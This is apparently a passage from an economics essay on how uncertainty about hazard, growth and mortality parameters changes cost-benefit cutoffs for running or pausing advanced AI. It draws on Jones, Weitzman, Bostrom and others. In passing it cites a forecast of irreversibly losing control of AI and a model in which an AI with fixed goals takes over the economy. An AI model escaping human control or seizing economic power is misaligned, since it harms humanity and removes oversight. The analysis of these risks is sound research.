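This example uses a lognormal distribution for the hazard rate δ, with a median of 1% a year and σ = 1.5, which gives a mean of 3.1%. The distribution needs no cap, because a rate per year, unlike a probability, can exceed 100%. The figures below come from averaging exp(−δT) numerically over the distribution.

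| Years | Survival at the median hazard | Survival at the mean hazard | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| 40 | 67% | 29% | 59% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 40% |

Over a single year, exp(−δT) is almost linear in δ for all but the most extreme hazards, so using the mean hazard gives nearly the right answer and using the median is much too optimistic. By 40 years the median is the better guide, though still too optimistic. By 100 years even the median is slightly too pessimistic.

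The highest tenth of the possible hazards, those above 6.8% a year, contributes 59% of the mean hazard but only 24% of the risk of extinction within 40 years. Making these hazards ten times as high raises the mean hazard from 3.1% to 19% a year and lowers survival at the mean hazard from 29% to less than 0.1%, but it lowers expected survival by only about 0.2 percentage points.

This is consistent with the rule that only the mean of a one-time risk matters. In each possible world, the probability of extinction over the whole 40 years, 1 − exp(−δT), is a one-time risk, so the figure to use is its mean, which here is 41%. Averaging the yearly hazards first and then compounding the result is a mistake.

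Using a single estimate of the hazard can make running AI look better or worse than it is. With log utility, 40 years of 10% growth raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 10, so running AI for that long is worthwhile if the chance of survival is at least 60%. A planner who uses the median hazard calculates a 67% chance and runs it. One who uses the mean hazard calculates 29% and concludes that running it would be much worse than pausing. Expected survival is 58.7%, so pausing is slightly better.

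### The unknown hazard has to persist

All of these gaps assume that the unknown hazard is the same every year. If each year instead has its own hazard of 0 or 2%, independent of earlier years, surviving one year gives no information about the next year's hazard. Expected survival is then (1 + exp(−0.02))/2 = 0.9901 over one year and 0.9901^40 = 0.672 over 40 years. Survival at the mean hazard is 0.670, so the gap nearly disappears. The gap is intermediate if the hazard changes less often, with expected survival of 0.684 if it is redrawn every decade and 0.697 if it is redrawn only once, halfway through.

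The reason lies in the cumulative hazard H, the sum of the hazards over the whole period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, uses the standard result that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), however the hazard is spread over time. The probability of survival, exp(−H), is convex in H, so the Jensen gap depends on how uncertain H is. With one permanent hazard, the standard deviation of H after 40 years is 40 × 1% = 0.4. With independent yearly hazards, good and bad years largely offset each other, so the standard deviation is only √40 × 1% = 0.06. The gap is roughly proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it is about forty times smaller when the yearly hazards are independent.

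A short period can therefore also have a large gap if the danger is great enough. Gan takes a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during 18 months of full-speed development from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That corresponds to H = 1.39. If H is equally likely to be half as large or one and a half times as large, the chance of catastrophe averages 69% rather than 75%.

Some of the uncertainty about AI risk concerns technical facts that are likely to last. If controlling systems smarter than their overseers is fundamentally difficult, it will probably still be difficult in 30 years, and a world where it turns out to be easy should stay comparatively safe. But the systems, the companies that build them and the rules they operate under will all change, and each change brings new uncertainty that earlier safe years do little to resolve. Weitzman calls his own assumption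 of persistence, a permanent shock that arrives overnight, "very extreme". For AI, the two-point gap of 0.054 over 40 years is therefore better treated as an upper limit for that amount of uncertainty. The true gap depends on how much of the uncertainty is about lasting facts.

### Hazards that rise with growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner study an AI that has taken over the economy with fixed goals and ignores the side effects of growth. The extinction hazard rises with consumption C:

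m(t) = ε · log C(t).

If consumption starts at 1, which in their units is subsistence, and grows at rate g, then log C(t) = gt and the hazard is εgt. Exponential growth thus makes the hazard rise along a straight line. Adding it up over T years gives a cumulative hazard of ½εgT², so survival is exp(−½εgT²). This has the shape of half a bell curve, and the area under it is humanity's expected lifespan:

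expected lifespan = √(π / (2εg)).

With g = 30% and ε = 0.001, that is 72 years. Doubling either number shortens it by 29%.

The formula is convex in ε, so uncertainty about ε also raises expected lifespan here. If ε is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019, the expected lifespan is 229 years in the first case and 53 in the second. The average is 141 years, almost twice the lifespan at the mean ε of 0.001. The effect is stronger for a constant hazard, where expected lifespan is one divided by the hazard. A hazard of exactly 1% a year gives 100 years, but an equal chance of 0.1% and 1.9% gives 526. When the hazard rises with growth, even worlds with a low ε eventually become dangerous, which limits how much they can raise the average.

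Expected lifespan exaggerates the gap, though, because it gives full weight to the very distant future. Growiec and Prettner point out that it can be infinite even if eventual extinction is certain. This happens in the gamma example with k = 1, where the survival probability, 100/(100 + T), falls to zero so slowly that the area under the curve is infinite. Discounting removes this problem because, with a constant hazard m and a discount rate ρ, the value of a steady flow of utility is proportional to 1/(ρ + m), which is convex in m but finite.

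That formula gives a rough estimate of how much the gap could change Growiec and Prettner's results. In a variant of their model, the hazard levels off at a maximum m̄. At ρ = 3% and 30% growth, they find that a planner with log utility would accept AI if m̄ were no higher than 1.65% a year. At a curvature of 1.5, the limit is 0.009%. Suppose m̄ is equally likely to be zero or twice the limit, and treat the hazard as constant from the start. Under log utility, the uncertainty raises the value of a steady flow by 14%. At a curvature of 1.5, the value is almost linear in the hazard over so small a range, and the gain is less than a thousandth of one percent, so a cautious planner can't count on uncertainty to make AI acceptable.

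If faster growth comes with more danger, the safe worlds, which dominate the average at long horizons, are also the ones where AI brings the least growth. In Jones's first model with log utility and a 40-year run, if growth is 5% a year in the safe world and 15% in the world with the 2% hazard, a year of life is worth 8 in the safe world and 12 in the dangerous one. The average value, allowing for extinction, is ½ · (8 + 0.449 × 12) = 6.70. Setting hazard and growth to their means also gives 6.70. The average would be 7.25 if growth were unrelated to danger, so the correlation cancels the whole gap.

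### A pause has a hazard of its own

The comparisons so far treat a world that doesn't run AI as perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead assume that the hazard depends on the level of technology, which includes nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as well as AI. They write X for cumulative risk, the hazard summed over all future time, so humanity survives indefinitely with probability exp(−X). That probability is above zero only if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough.

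If technology stagnates, the hazard stays constant, X grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually happens. Faster growth can be safer in the long run, either because it shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology or because richer societies spend more on safety. In an illustrative simulation that starts from a hazard of 0.1% a year today, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a 65% chance of permanent survival under the best policy, which corresponds to X = 0.43. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If X were instead equally likely to be 50% lower or 50% higher, expected survival would be 66.5%, a gain about twice as large as the one from jumping ten years ahead.

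Their conclusion that stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable requires certainty that the hazard is above zero. If there is some chance that today's technology poses no such danger, expected survival under stagnation never falls below that chance. A gamma distribution gives no such lower bound, because its effective hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/T, just too slowly for X to stay finite.

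Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, which comes from developing new technology rather than from technology that already exists. If that is the only risk, stagnation is safe and a pause has no Jensen gap. In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models that assume stagnation is safe, and they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive. Gan combines both kinds of risk, so a pause in AI development removes the danger of the next step but not the danger from models already in use.

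If a pause has an uncertain hazard, uncertainty raises its expected survival too, but the two gaps need not be similar in size. For small cumulative hazards, the gap grows with the square of the hazard. Suppose racing has a hazard of 0 or 2% a year and pausing has one of 0 or 0.2%, with each value equally likely. Over a century, averaging survival across the two hazards, instead of computing it at the mean hazard, adds 20 percentage points under the race and less than half a point under the pause. The pause would need a thousand years to gain 20 points, and discounting makes such a distant gain almost worthless. At a discount rate of 2%, the uncertainty raises the value of a steady flow of utility by 12.5% under the race and by 0.2% under the pause.

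## Uncertain growth: a penalty only when utility is more curved than the logarithm

The growth rate determines how rich people become while humanity survives with AI, and the hazard rate determines how long that is likely to be. In the standard models, uncertainty about growth lowers expected welfare only if γ is above 1, because growth compounds before the utility function converts consumption into wellbeing. Most people dislike gambling with their income, but that aversion alone does not make uncertain growth lower expected welfare.

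### Levels and rates

Suppose AI runs for 40 years in the first model by Jones, and growth is equally likely to be 5% or 15% a year. Consumption ends up at either 7.4 or 403 times today's level, an average of 205. At the mean growth rate of 10%, it would be 54.6 times. Uncertainty about the rate raises average consumption almost fourfold because compounding is convex, but the concavity of utility works in the other direction.

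The table compares the average utility of the two outcomes with the plug-in values at the mean growth rate and at mean consumption. As before, ū is reset for each γ.

| Curvature γ | Average utility | Utility at mean growth (10%) | Utility at mean consumption (205) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 32.7 |
| 1 (log) | 10 | 10 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 6.931 | 6.982 | 6.995 |

Uncertainty about the level of consumption lowers utility in every row, because the second derivative of utility with respect to c, −γ · c^(−γ−1), is negative whenever γ is positive.

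For the growth rate, put c₀·exp(gT) into the utility function before differentiating. Utility is then

ū + (c₀·exp(gT))^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

and its second derivative with respect to g is

(1 − γ) · T² · (c₀·exp(gT))^(1−γ).

Every factor in this expression is positive except possibly (1 − γ), which therefore determines the sign. Utility is convex in the growth rate when γ < 1, so uncertainty raises average utility, and concave when γ > 1, so uncertainty lowers it. When γ = 1, the logarithm undoes the exponential and utility is ū + log c₀ + gT, which is linear in g.

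The Jensen gap depends on which variable the modeller averages, because expected utility stays the same while the plug-in value it is compared with changes. With log utility, a modeller gets the correct expected utility by plugging in the mean growth rate over the next 40 years, but not by plugging in mean consumption at the end of that period. Climate economists also have to choose between levels and growth rates. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2012) assumes that warming reduces the growth rate of GDP rather than its level, which makes the damage to future GDP permanent.

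### Coin flips at γ = 2

In Jones's second model, welfare at γ = 2 is 350 minus a shortfall of 1/(0.02 + g). Growth below the mean raises the shortfall by more than growth equally far above the mean lowers it.

If growth with AI is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the shortfall is 25 in the first case and 5 in the second. The average is 15, compared with 8.3 if growth is guaranteed to be 10%. Expected welfare is therefore 335 instead of 341.7, and the cutoff risk falls from 4.9% to 1 − 325/335 = 3.0%. Guaranteed growth of only 4.7% would give the same expected welfare.

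Replacing the 18% growth rate with an immediate singularity raises expected welfare only slightly, to 337.5, because the shortfall is then either 25 or zero with equal probability. The cutoff is 3.7%, about half the 7.1% that a certain singularity would justify and lower than the cutoff for guaranteed growth of 10%. At γ = 2, an even chance of infinite consumption is worth the same as guaranteed growth of 6%.

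Jones reports the cutoffs at γ = 2 and 3 for growth that is certain, and shows that if γ is 1 or less, a singularity that is sure to happen justifies any risk short of certain extinction. The other figures in the table are calculated from his formula.

| Curvature γ | 10% for certain | 2% or 18% | 2% or a singularity | Singularity for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 36% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
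| 1.5 | 10.3% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

With log utility, welfare is 300 + 2,500·g, so the cutoff stays at 36% for any spread of growth rates with a mean of 10%. The singularity columns are consistent with this, because any nonzero chance of infinite growth makes the mean growth rate infinite.

Above γ = 1, the mean growth rate can be a very poor guide. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI leaves growth at 2% and a 10% chance that it raises growth to 82%. The mean is still 10%, but at γ = 2 the cutoff is only 0.7%. Extreme growth scenarios raise the mean but add little to welfare, because people in them soon get close to the utility ceiling. By contrast, the upper tail of a one-time risk counts in full. Someone who thinks AI will probably have little effect but could have an extreme one should therefore be much less willing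 to gamble than their mean forecasts suggest.

### Where the half-variance formula fails

At γ = 2, the second derivative of welfare with respect to growth is −2/(0.02 + g)³. With a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the half-variance approximation gives

½ · (−2/0.12³) · 0.08² = −3.7.

The true gap is −6.7, so the formula recovers only 56% of it and puts the cutoff at 3.8% instead of 3.0%.

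The missing part follows a simple pattern. Write x for the square of the standard deviation divided by the mean of 0.02 + g, which here is (0.08/0.12)² = 0.44. For two equally likely growth rates, the exact gap is

−(1/0.12) · (x + x² + x³ + …),

and the approximation keeps only the first term, a share of 1 − x. For growth of 8% or 12%, x is 0.03 and the approximation is almost perfect. For growth of 0% or 20%, it captures less than a third of the gap. When x reaches 1, the series no longer has a finite sum, although its first term still looks harmless.

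### Growth that turns negative

That point comes when the lower growth rate is −2%, but AI adoption stops being worthwhile well before then. With two equally likely growth rates and a mean of 10%, the threshold is a lower rate of about 0.2%. For example, if growth is equally likely to be −1% or 21%, the shortfalls are 100 and 4.3, and expected welfare is 297.8, well below the 325 without AI. Adoption is then a mistake even if it carries no risk of extinction.

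At a growth rate of −2%, falling consumption makes the loss of utility grow by 2% a year, which offsets the 2% by which R discounts the future. Every later year then adds as much to the total loss as the first, so welfare is minus infinity. Any normal distribution for g, however narrow, puts some probability on rates below −2%. Taken literally, the formula therefore gives an expected welfare of minus infinity.

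Below γ = 1, the same problem arises when growth is high. At γ = 0.5, utility depends on the square root of consumption, so it eventually grows half as fast as consumption. Once growth reaches 4%, utility grows as fast as R discounts it, so welfare is infinite. Any chance of such growth, even one in a million, would justify any risk short of certain extinction. If the world without AI also had such a chance, both options would have infinite welfare and the formula could not rank them.

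These infinities depend on constant growth rates that last forever. A society whose economy shrank by 1% a year because of AI would presumably try to stop using it. If it could stop at once and return to 2% growth, the gamble between −1% and 21% would have a cutoff of 3.1%. But expected welfare can also be infinite over a fixed period.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls this result the "dismal theorem". He was writing about extreme warming, and guessed very roughly that doubling greenhouse gases might eventually raise temperatures by more than 10°C with 5% probability and by more than 20°C with 1% probability. The same mathematics applies to any uncertainty about growth that includes deep economic collapse.

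The model has two periods. Future consumption is exp(Y) times today's, so Y is total growth on a logarithmic scale, after subtracting all damage. One more unit of consumption in the future is worth exp(−γY) times as much as a unit today. This ratio is marginal utility, and it becomes very large if the future is very poor. If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, its expected value is

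exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²).

Uncertainty raises this number, but it stays finite.

In practice, people have to infer s from a finite number n of observations, such as past growth rates or the results of scientific studies. Weitzman starts with prior beliefs proportional to s^(−k), a form that favours no particular scale, and updates them with the data. Large values of s become improbable but never impossible. He then forecasts Y by averaging over bell curves of every width. The result is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Far from the centre, its density falls only in proportion to |Y|^(−(n+k)).

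In the bad tail, probability therefore falls as a power of the size of the disaster, while marginal utility rises exponentially. If n + k is 10, doubling a large fall in log consumption makes it about a thousand times less likely, but doubling it from 10 to 20 log units multiplies marginal utility at γ = 2 by about 485 million. More data increase the power, but with any finite amount of data, marginal utility eventually rises faster than probability falls. Expected marginal utility is infinite, which seems to imply that society should give up nearly all its present consumption to provide for the future.

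Weitzman did not leave the infinity in his model. He assumed a minimum level of consumption D, at which people die and utility is zero, and tied it to the value of life. At γ = 2,

D = 1/(1 + λ),

where λ is the value of avoiding death, measured in units of current consumption. Values of statistical life suggest a λ of around 100, which puts D at about 1% of today's consumption. For the end of civilization he considers much higher values, such as 1,000, which puts D at about 0.1%. With λ = 6, the same formula gives the zero point in Jones's baseline, one seventh of today's consumption. The theorem itself states that, for any given amount of data, expected marginal utility exceeds every limit as λ increases.

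Jones's test compares total utility, not marginal utility, so the value of γ matters again. With a Student-t distribution for Y and no floor, expected utility is minus infinity if γ is above 1, because of the bad tail. If γ is below 1, it is plus infinity, because the good tail is equally fat. With log utility (γ = 1), it is ū plus the mean of Y, which is finite with even a few observations. Weitzman's result for marginal utility holds in all three cases.

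### Objections and replies

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) and credited John Geweke with an early example. Geweke had shown in 2001 that expected utility can be infinite when the mean and variance of growth are unknown, except with log utility.

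One of Nordhaus's objections is that infinite marginal utility leads to absurd choices. A society with this utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when preventing them is ruinously expensive.

He also objects that the theorem contains no policy. An infinite expected loss is no basis for choosing among a government's options if none of them can change the worst outcomes, because the tail is then the same for every option and drops out of the comparison. For AI, this means that a risk of economic collapse counts against racing only to the extent that pausing would lower it.

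Several economists have made the related point that infinite marginal utility from the first unit saved doesn't imply that people should save everything. Once they have saved a little, their future consumption can't be zero, so the value of saving more is finite. Suppose that, without saving, future consumption has a 99% chance of equalling today's and a 1% chance of being zero. At γ = 2 and with no discounting, the best amount to save is about 13% of today's consumption. If the chance of zero consumption is one in a million, the best amount is about 0.6%.

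Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that this requires a completely safe way to transfer consumption into the future, whereas cutting emissions only changes the odds of disaster. He therefore assumes that spending can thin the tail of the temperature distribution and asks when expected utility is finite. If the density of warming falls with the square of temperature and damage rises with the square, expected utility is finite only if γ is below 1.5. With a steeper damage function that Weitzman had estimated, γ has to be below 1.15. If no affordable policy thins the tail enough, total willingness to pay is unlimited too. Millner's version is closer to the choice between racing and pausing AI development, because a pause also changes the odds instead of transferring consumption safely.

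Whether real tails are fat enough is partly an empirical question. Nordhaus examined declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that their frequency follows a power law. The exponent was about 4.2 for declines above 15% and about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for declines above 70%. Taking an exponent of 3, he calculates that γ would have to be at least 4 to produce an infinity, which is higher than most economists consider realistic. This threshold is correct for expected utility, but for expected marginal utility it should be 3, because his estimates describe cumulative probabilities and the density falls one power more slowly.

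These data make infinite expected losses look unlikely at γ = 2, but they concern declines in single countries, most of which could still trade with the rest of the world or receive its help. They also provide little evidence about falls of 99% or more, which drive the theorem's result. Weitzman's theorem requires a power law in growth, before compounding. A power law in the level of consumption is a much milder assumption, because on a logarithmic scale it becomes an exponential tail, which is thin by his definition.

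Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that fat tails are plausible but argues that they are not decisive. He assumes that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, and he compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. With γ = 2 and no limit on marginal utility, expected marginal utility is infinite under the fat tail and 13 under the thin one. He then caps marginal utility at the value it reaches when consumption falls to some very low level.

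The point at which marginal utility stops rising matters as much as the shape of the tail. If it stops rising when consumption falls to a seventh of normal, as at Jones's zero point, Pindyck's formulas give 9.0 for the fat tail and 11.2 for the thin one. The thin-tailed distribution then gives the stronger case for action, because it puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. If marginal utility keeps rising until consumption falls to a sixteenth of normal, the fat tail gives the higher value, 17.0 against 13.0.

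Pindyck adds that society faces other possible catastrophes besides climate change. If it faced twelve and would pay 10% of GDP to avert each one on its own, it couldn't pay 120% of GDP to avert them all. The money comes from the same budget, so willingness to pay to avert any one of them must fall.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He regards the infinity as a warning that the results depend on how the modeller cuts off the tail. He adds that any cut-off replaces the infinity with a large number that is very sensitive to the details. Nordhaus also criticizes the standard utility function for producing extreme results. Weitzman replies that Nordhaus uses the same function in his own climate model, so if the choice of function matters so much, that model's moderate conclusions are fragile too.

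Nordhaus also suggests that society could observe the climate and change course. Weitzman doubts that it could do so in time, because about a fifth of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains there after 1,000 years. For AI, the equivalent question is whether people could still withdraw a harmful system once the economy depended on it.

Weitzman considers a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model. Policy should then lean towards the fat-tailed model, because it predicts much larger losses. This is the same rule as averaging welfare over parameters, applied to whole models. Without a limit on losses, however, the rule is too strong, because even a 0.1% credence in the fat-tailed model would make expected welfare minus infinity.

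Millner sorts the objections into three groups: policy relevance, fat tails and the utility function. He finds that small extensions of the model answer the first two groups, and that only the objection to the utility function is robust. Changing that function raises the question of how bad a catastrophe is, which statistics can't settle and individual preferences don't easily settle. He shows that society's utility can be unbounded even if every individual's is bounded, because a few extremely cautious people can dominate the total.

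### Ceilings and floors

When γ is above 1, Jones's utility function has a ceiling but no floor, so utility can fall without limit in a collapse.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance that consumption shrinks by 5% a year forever. The mean growth rate is 9.85%. Using that mean in the formula at γ = 2 gives a cutoff of 4.8%, almost the same as for a certain 10%. The expected-welfare cutoff depends on how far utility can fall, as the table shows. The table's figures all come from Jones's formula, with ū kept at 7.

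| Limit on the decline | Expected welfare with AI | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|---|
| Utility never falls below zero | 339.4 | 4.2% |
| Consumption stops falling at 1% of today's level | 328.9 | 1.2% |
| Consumption stops falling at 0.1% of today's level | 289.5 | none, since pausing is always better |
| No limit | minus infinity | none, since pausing is always better |

Weitzman's reply to his critics applies fully to the middle rows. Both floors remove the infinity, but they lead to opposite decisions for any extinction risk below 1.2%, and there is no good evidence for choosing between them.

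The first row is more stable because death is its worst possible outcome. A 1% chance of economic collapse can't lower expected welfare more than a 1% chance of extinction, and small changes in the assumed tail change the cutoff only slightly. In the two middle rows, people near the floor count as far worse off than if they had died. Whether a future could be worse than extinction is an ethical question, and anyone who thinks it could can't assume that the tail of bad growth outcomes is negligible.

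### An infinite expected wait

Growth models of AI have produced another infinite average, this time for the date of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen within months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a model in which the quality of AI software, A, grows according to

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε).

The exponent ε is positive if better software speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of new ideas slows it down. In that case A becomes infinite after a finite time. If a is the current growth rate of A, the waiting time is

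T = 1/(ε · a).

Their illustration uses a working paper by Chan and colleagues in which software quality doubles every 4.5 months at first and the central estimate of ε is 0.39. These values give a wait of about 17 months. In the full model, improvements arrive at random times, so the date is uncertain even if ε is known, but the mean is still finite.

Uncertainty about ε has a much larger effect, because the wait T is convex in ε and goes to infinity as ε approaches zero. If ε has positive probability density near zero, the chance that it lies between zero and a small number is roughly proportional to that number, so the chance that the wait exceeds t is roughly proportional to 1/t. This tail is fat enough to make the expected wait infinite, even though an explosion is certain whenever ε is positive.

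Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution based on a published range for the returns to AI research, which gives a 74% chance that ε is positive. When ε is positive, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten. At long horizons, the average wait grows by about six months each time the horizon doubles, without limit. They stress that these numbers are not forecasts.

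Discounted welfare stays finite at γ = 2. Suppose growth remains at 2% until the explosion and consumption is infinite from then on, which is far more than an explosion in software quality would guarantee. An explosion after T years removes the part of the shortfall that would have come later, which is worth

25 · exp(−0.04·T).

This is 25 units if the explosion is immediate and close to zero if it is centuries away, so the average lies between these limits however long the expected wait. With the illustrative distribution and no extinction risk, the average is about 22 units if ε is positive. That corresponds to a cutoff of 6.4%, compared with 7.1% for an immediate singularity. If growth stays at 2% in the other 26% of cases, the cutoff is 4.8%.

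The mean waiting time is infinite, so plugging it into this formula would give a gain of zero and therefore a cutoff of zero, even though half of the explosions come within a year and a half. The median would be a much better single figure here.

Discounting alone doesn't keep welfare finite. With log utility, infinite consumption has infinite value at any finite date, so even a very late explosion would justify any risk short of certain extinction. That conclusion also depends on A becoming infinite. In a variant of the model, Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research, and A then remains finite at every date, though progress still accelerates enormously.

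## Uncertain gains in lifespan raise the risk worth taking

AI might also help people live longer. At γ = 2, uncertainty about that benefit raises expected welfare, whereas uncertainty about growth lowers it.

If everyone faces the same yearly death rate m at every age, life expectancy is 1/m. Humanity's expected lifespan under a constant extinction hazard has the same form. Because 1/m is convex, uncertainty about m raises average life expectancy if the mean of m stays the same. Suppose AI's medical advances leave the death rate equally likely to be 0.2% or 1%. Life expectancy is then either 500 or 100 years, which averages to 300, whereas at the mean death rate of 0.6% it would be 167.

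Discounting flattens this curve without changing its general shape. The death rate m adds to the discount rate ρ, as the extinction hazard does, so a steady flow of one unit a year is worth 1/(m + ρ). *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on the economist Olivier Blanchard's "perpetual youth" model, in which mortality alone makes people discount the future exponentially.

### Halving the death rate

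In Jones's second model, the death rate is part of R, and welfare with AI at γ = 2 is 7/R − 1/(R + g). If AI halves mortality from 1% to 0.5%, R falls from 2% to 1.5%, and welfare with AI rises from 341.7 to 458.0. The cutoff risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Growth alone could not raise the cutoff this far, since even an immediate singularity justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so the diminishing value of consumption doesn't limit their benefit.

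If the death rate is instead equally likely to be zero or 1%, the mean is still 0.5%, but welfare is either 690.9 or 341.7. Average welfare is 516.3, and the cutoff rises further, to 37%. The Jensen gap is 58 units, almost nine times as large as the gap when growth is either 2% or 18%, and in the opposite direction. The half-variance approximation gives 52, which is fairly close.

The table shows the cutoffs with 10% growth. Jones reports the cutoffs at γ = 2 and 3 for a death rate known with certainty, and the others come from his formula.

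| Curvature γ | Death rate stays at 1% | 0.5% for certain | 0 or 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 37% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 35% |

Most of the increase from the first column to the last comes from the lower mean, not from the uncertainty. A death rate of zero is also an extreme assumption, because it rules out even fatal accidents. If the death rate could instead be 0.25% or 0.75%, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 31%, only two percentage points higher than when the rate is known to be 0.5%.

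The gap grows quickly as R approaches zero. In one version, Jones sets ρ − b to −0.45%, so that births outweigh time preference. Halving mortality then lowers R to 0.05%, and the cutoff for a singularity at γ = 2 is 91%. If the death rate fell to 0.45% or less, R would no longer be positive and welfare would be infinite. Any chance of that would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

These results partly reflect population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate b constant, so a lower death rate m makes the population grow faster forever, and his planner values each additional person as much as the last. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* replaces population in the welfare formula with its logarithm. Population is exp((b − m)t), so its logarithm is linear in m and the Jensen gap disappears. The post also tries a function more curved than the logarithm, which makes the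 gap negative. The same rule applies to uncertain growth in consumption.

Jones shows that longer lives can have a large value even without population growth. In another example, N people are born each year, everyone lives for the same number of years, and there is no discounting. Welfare is then proportional to life expectancy, so doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. Uncertainty about life expectancy makes no difference in this example because welfare is linear in life expectancy.

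### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the people alive today. He estimates that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. The death rate would then stay at about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

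If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. In general, the cutoff is

1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are weights for the quality of life. Bostrom also considers a launch that extends life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing remains unsolved. With no change in quality of life, the cutoff is then 33%.

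Suppose each of these outcomes has a probability of one half if humanity survives. Averaging the death rates, 1/1,400 and 1/60, gives 0.87% a year, which means a life expectancy of 115 years and a cutoff of 65%. Averaging the life expectancies gives 730 years and a cutoff of 94.5%.

Bostrom's rule compares expected years of life, so it requires the second calculation. At a risk of 80%, launching gives a 10% chance of 1,400 years, a 10% chance of 60 and an 80% chance of none. The average is 146 years, well above 40. A planner who used the mean death rate would get 0.2 × 115 = 23 years and decide not to launch.

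The planner must choose before knowing which outcome will occur, so the choice depends on average life-years, not on the average cutoff. This mistake is easy to miss because the cutoff formula is linear in m₁, which may make uncertainty about m₁ seem harmless. Averaging the cutoffs for the two outcomes, 97% and 33%, gives 65% again.

### Which mean?

The same uncertain belief about lifespan can be stated in terms of the death rate, life expectancy, or the logarithm of either, but the lifespan implied by the mean depends on which quantity is averaged.

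| Quantity averaged | Life expectancy it implies | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 115 years | 65% |
| Logarithm of the death rate or of life expectancy | 290 years | 86% |
| Life expectancy | 730 years | 94.5% |

Expected welfare is the same in every row because the two possible futures and their probabilities don't change. Only plug-in welfare changes, so the Jensen gap is large when the modeller averages the death rate and zero when they average life expectancy. Setting a parameter "to its mean" is therefore ambiguous unless the modeller says which form of it they are averaging.

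With discounting at rate ρ, a life expectancy of L years is worth L/(1 + ρL). This value is concave in L and convex in the death rate, so expected welfare is below welfare at the mean life expectancy and above welfare at the mean death rate. The figures below apply Bostrom's three discount rates to the same even chance of 60 or 1,400 years.

| Discount rate | Cutoff at the mean death rate | Cutoff from expected welfare | Cutoff at mean life expectancy |
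|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 1.5% | 41% | 47.5% | 59% |
| 3% | 30% | 33% | 43% |
| 5% | 22% | 23% | 31.5% |

At a 3% discount rate, the difference between using the mean death rate and calculating correctly shrinks from 29 percentage points to three. Discounting also lowers the cutoff, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. Even if those years were guaranteed to anyone who survived the launch, the cutoff would be only 44%.

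### When extra years lose value

Under Bostrom's linear rule, 1,400 years of life are exactly 35 times as good as 40. Someone who followed this rule would therefore be indifferent about taking a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, a bet that Bostrom expects few people to accept. He also tries a version in which the value of L years is proportional to L^α, with α between 0.65 and 0.85, a range he takes from health economics.

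With the middle value of 0.74 and no discounting, an even chance of 60 or 1,400 years has a cutoff of 87%, down from 94.5%. Using the mean death rate instead would give 54%, so the gap remains large. The gap would disappear only if the value of life-years were much more curved, for example if it were proportional to −1/L, which is linear in the death rate. But that function makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk would be acceptable.

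Combining α = 0.74 with a 3% discount rate lowers the cutoff to 25%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, as Bostrom assumes in his main examples, the cutoff rises to 55%. These adjustments affect the cutoff far more than the remaining Jensen gap does. In an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises against fixating on the specific numbers.

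### How likely are very long lives?

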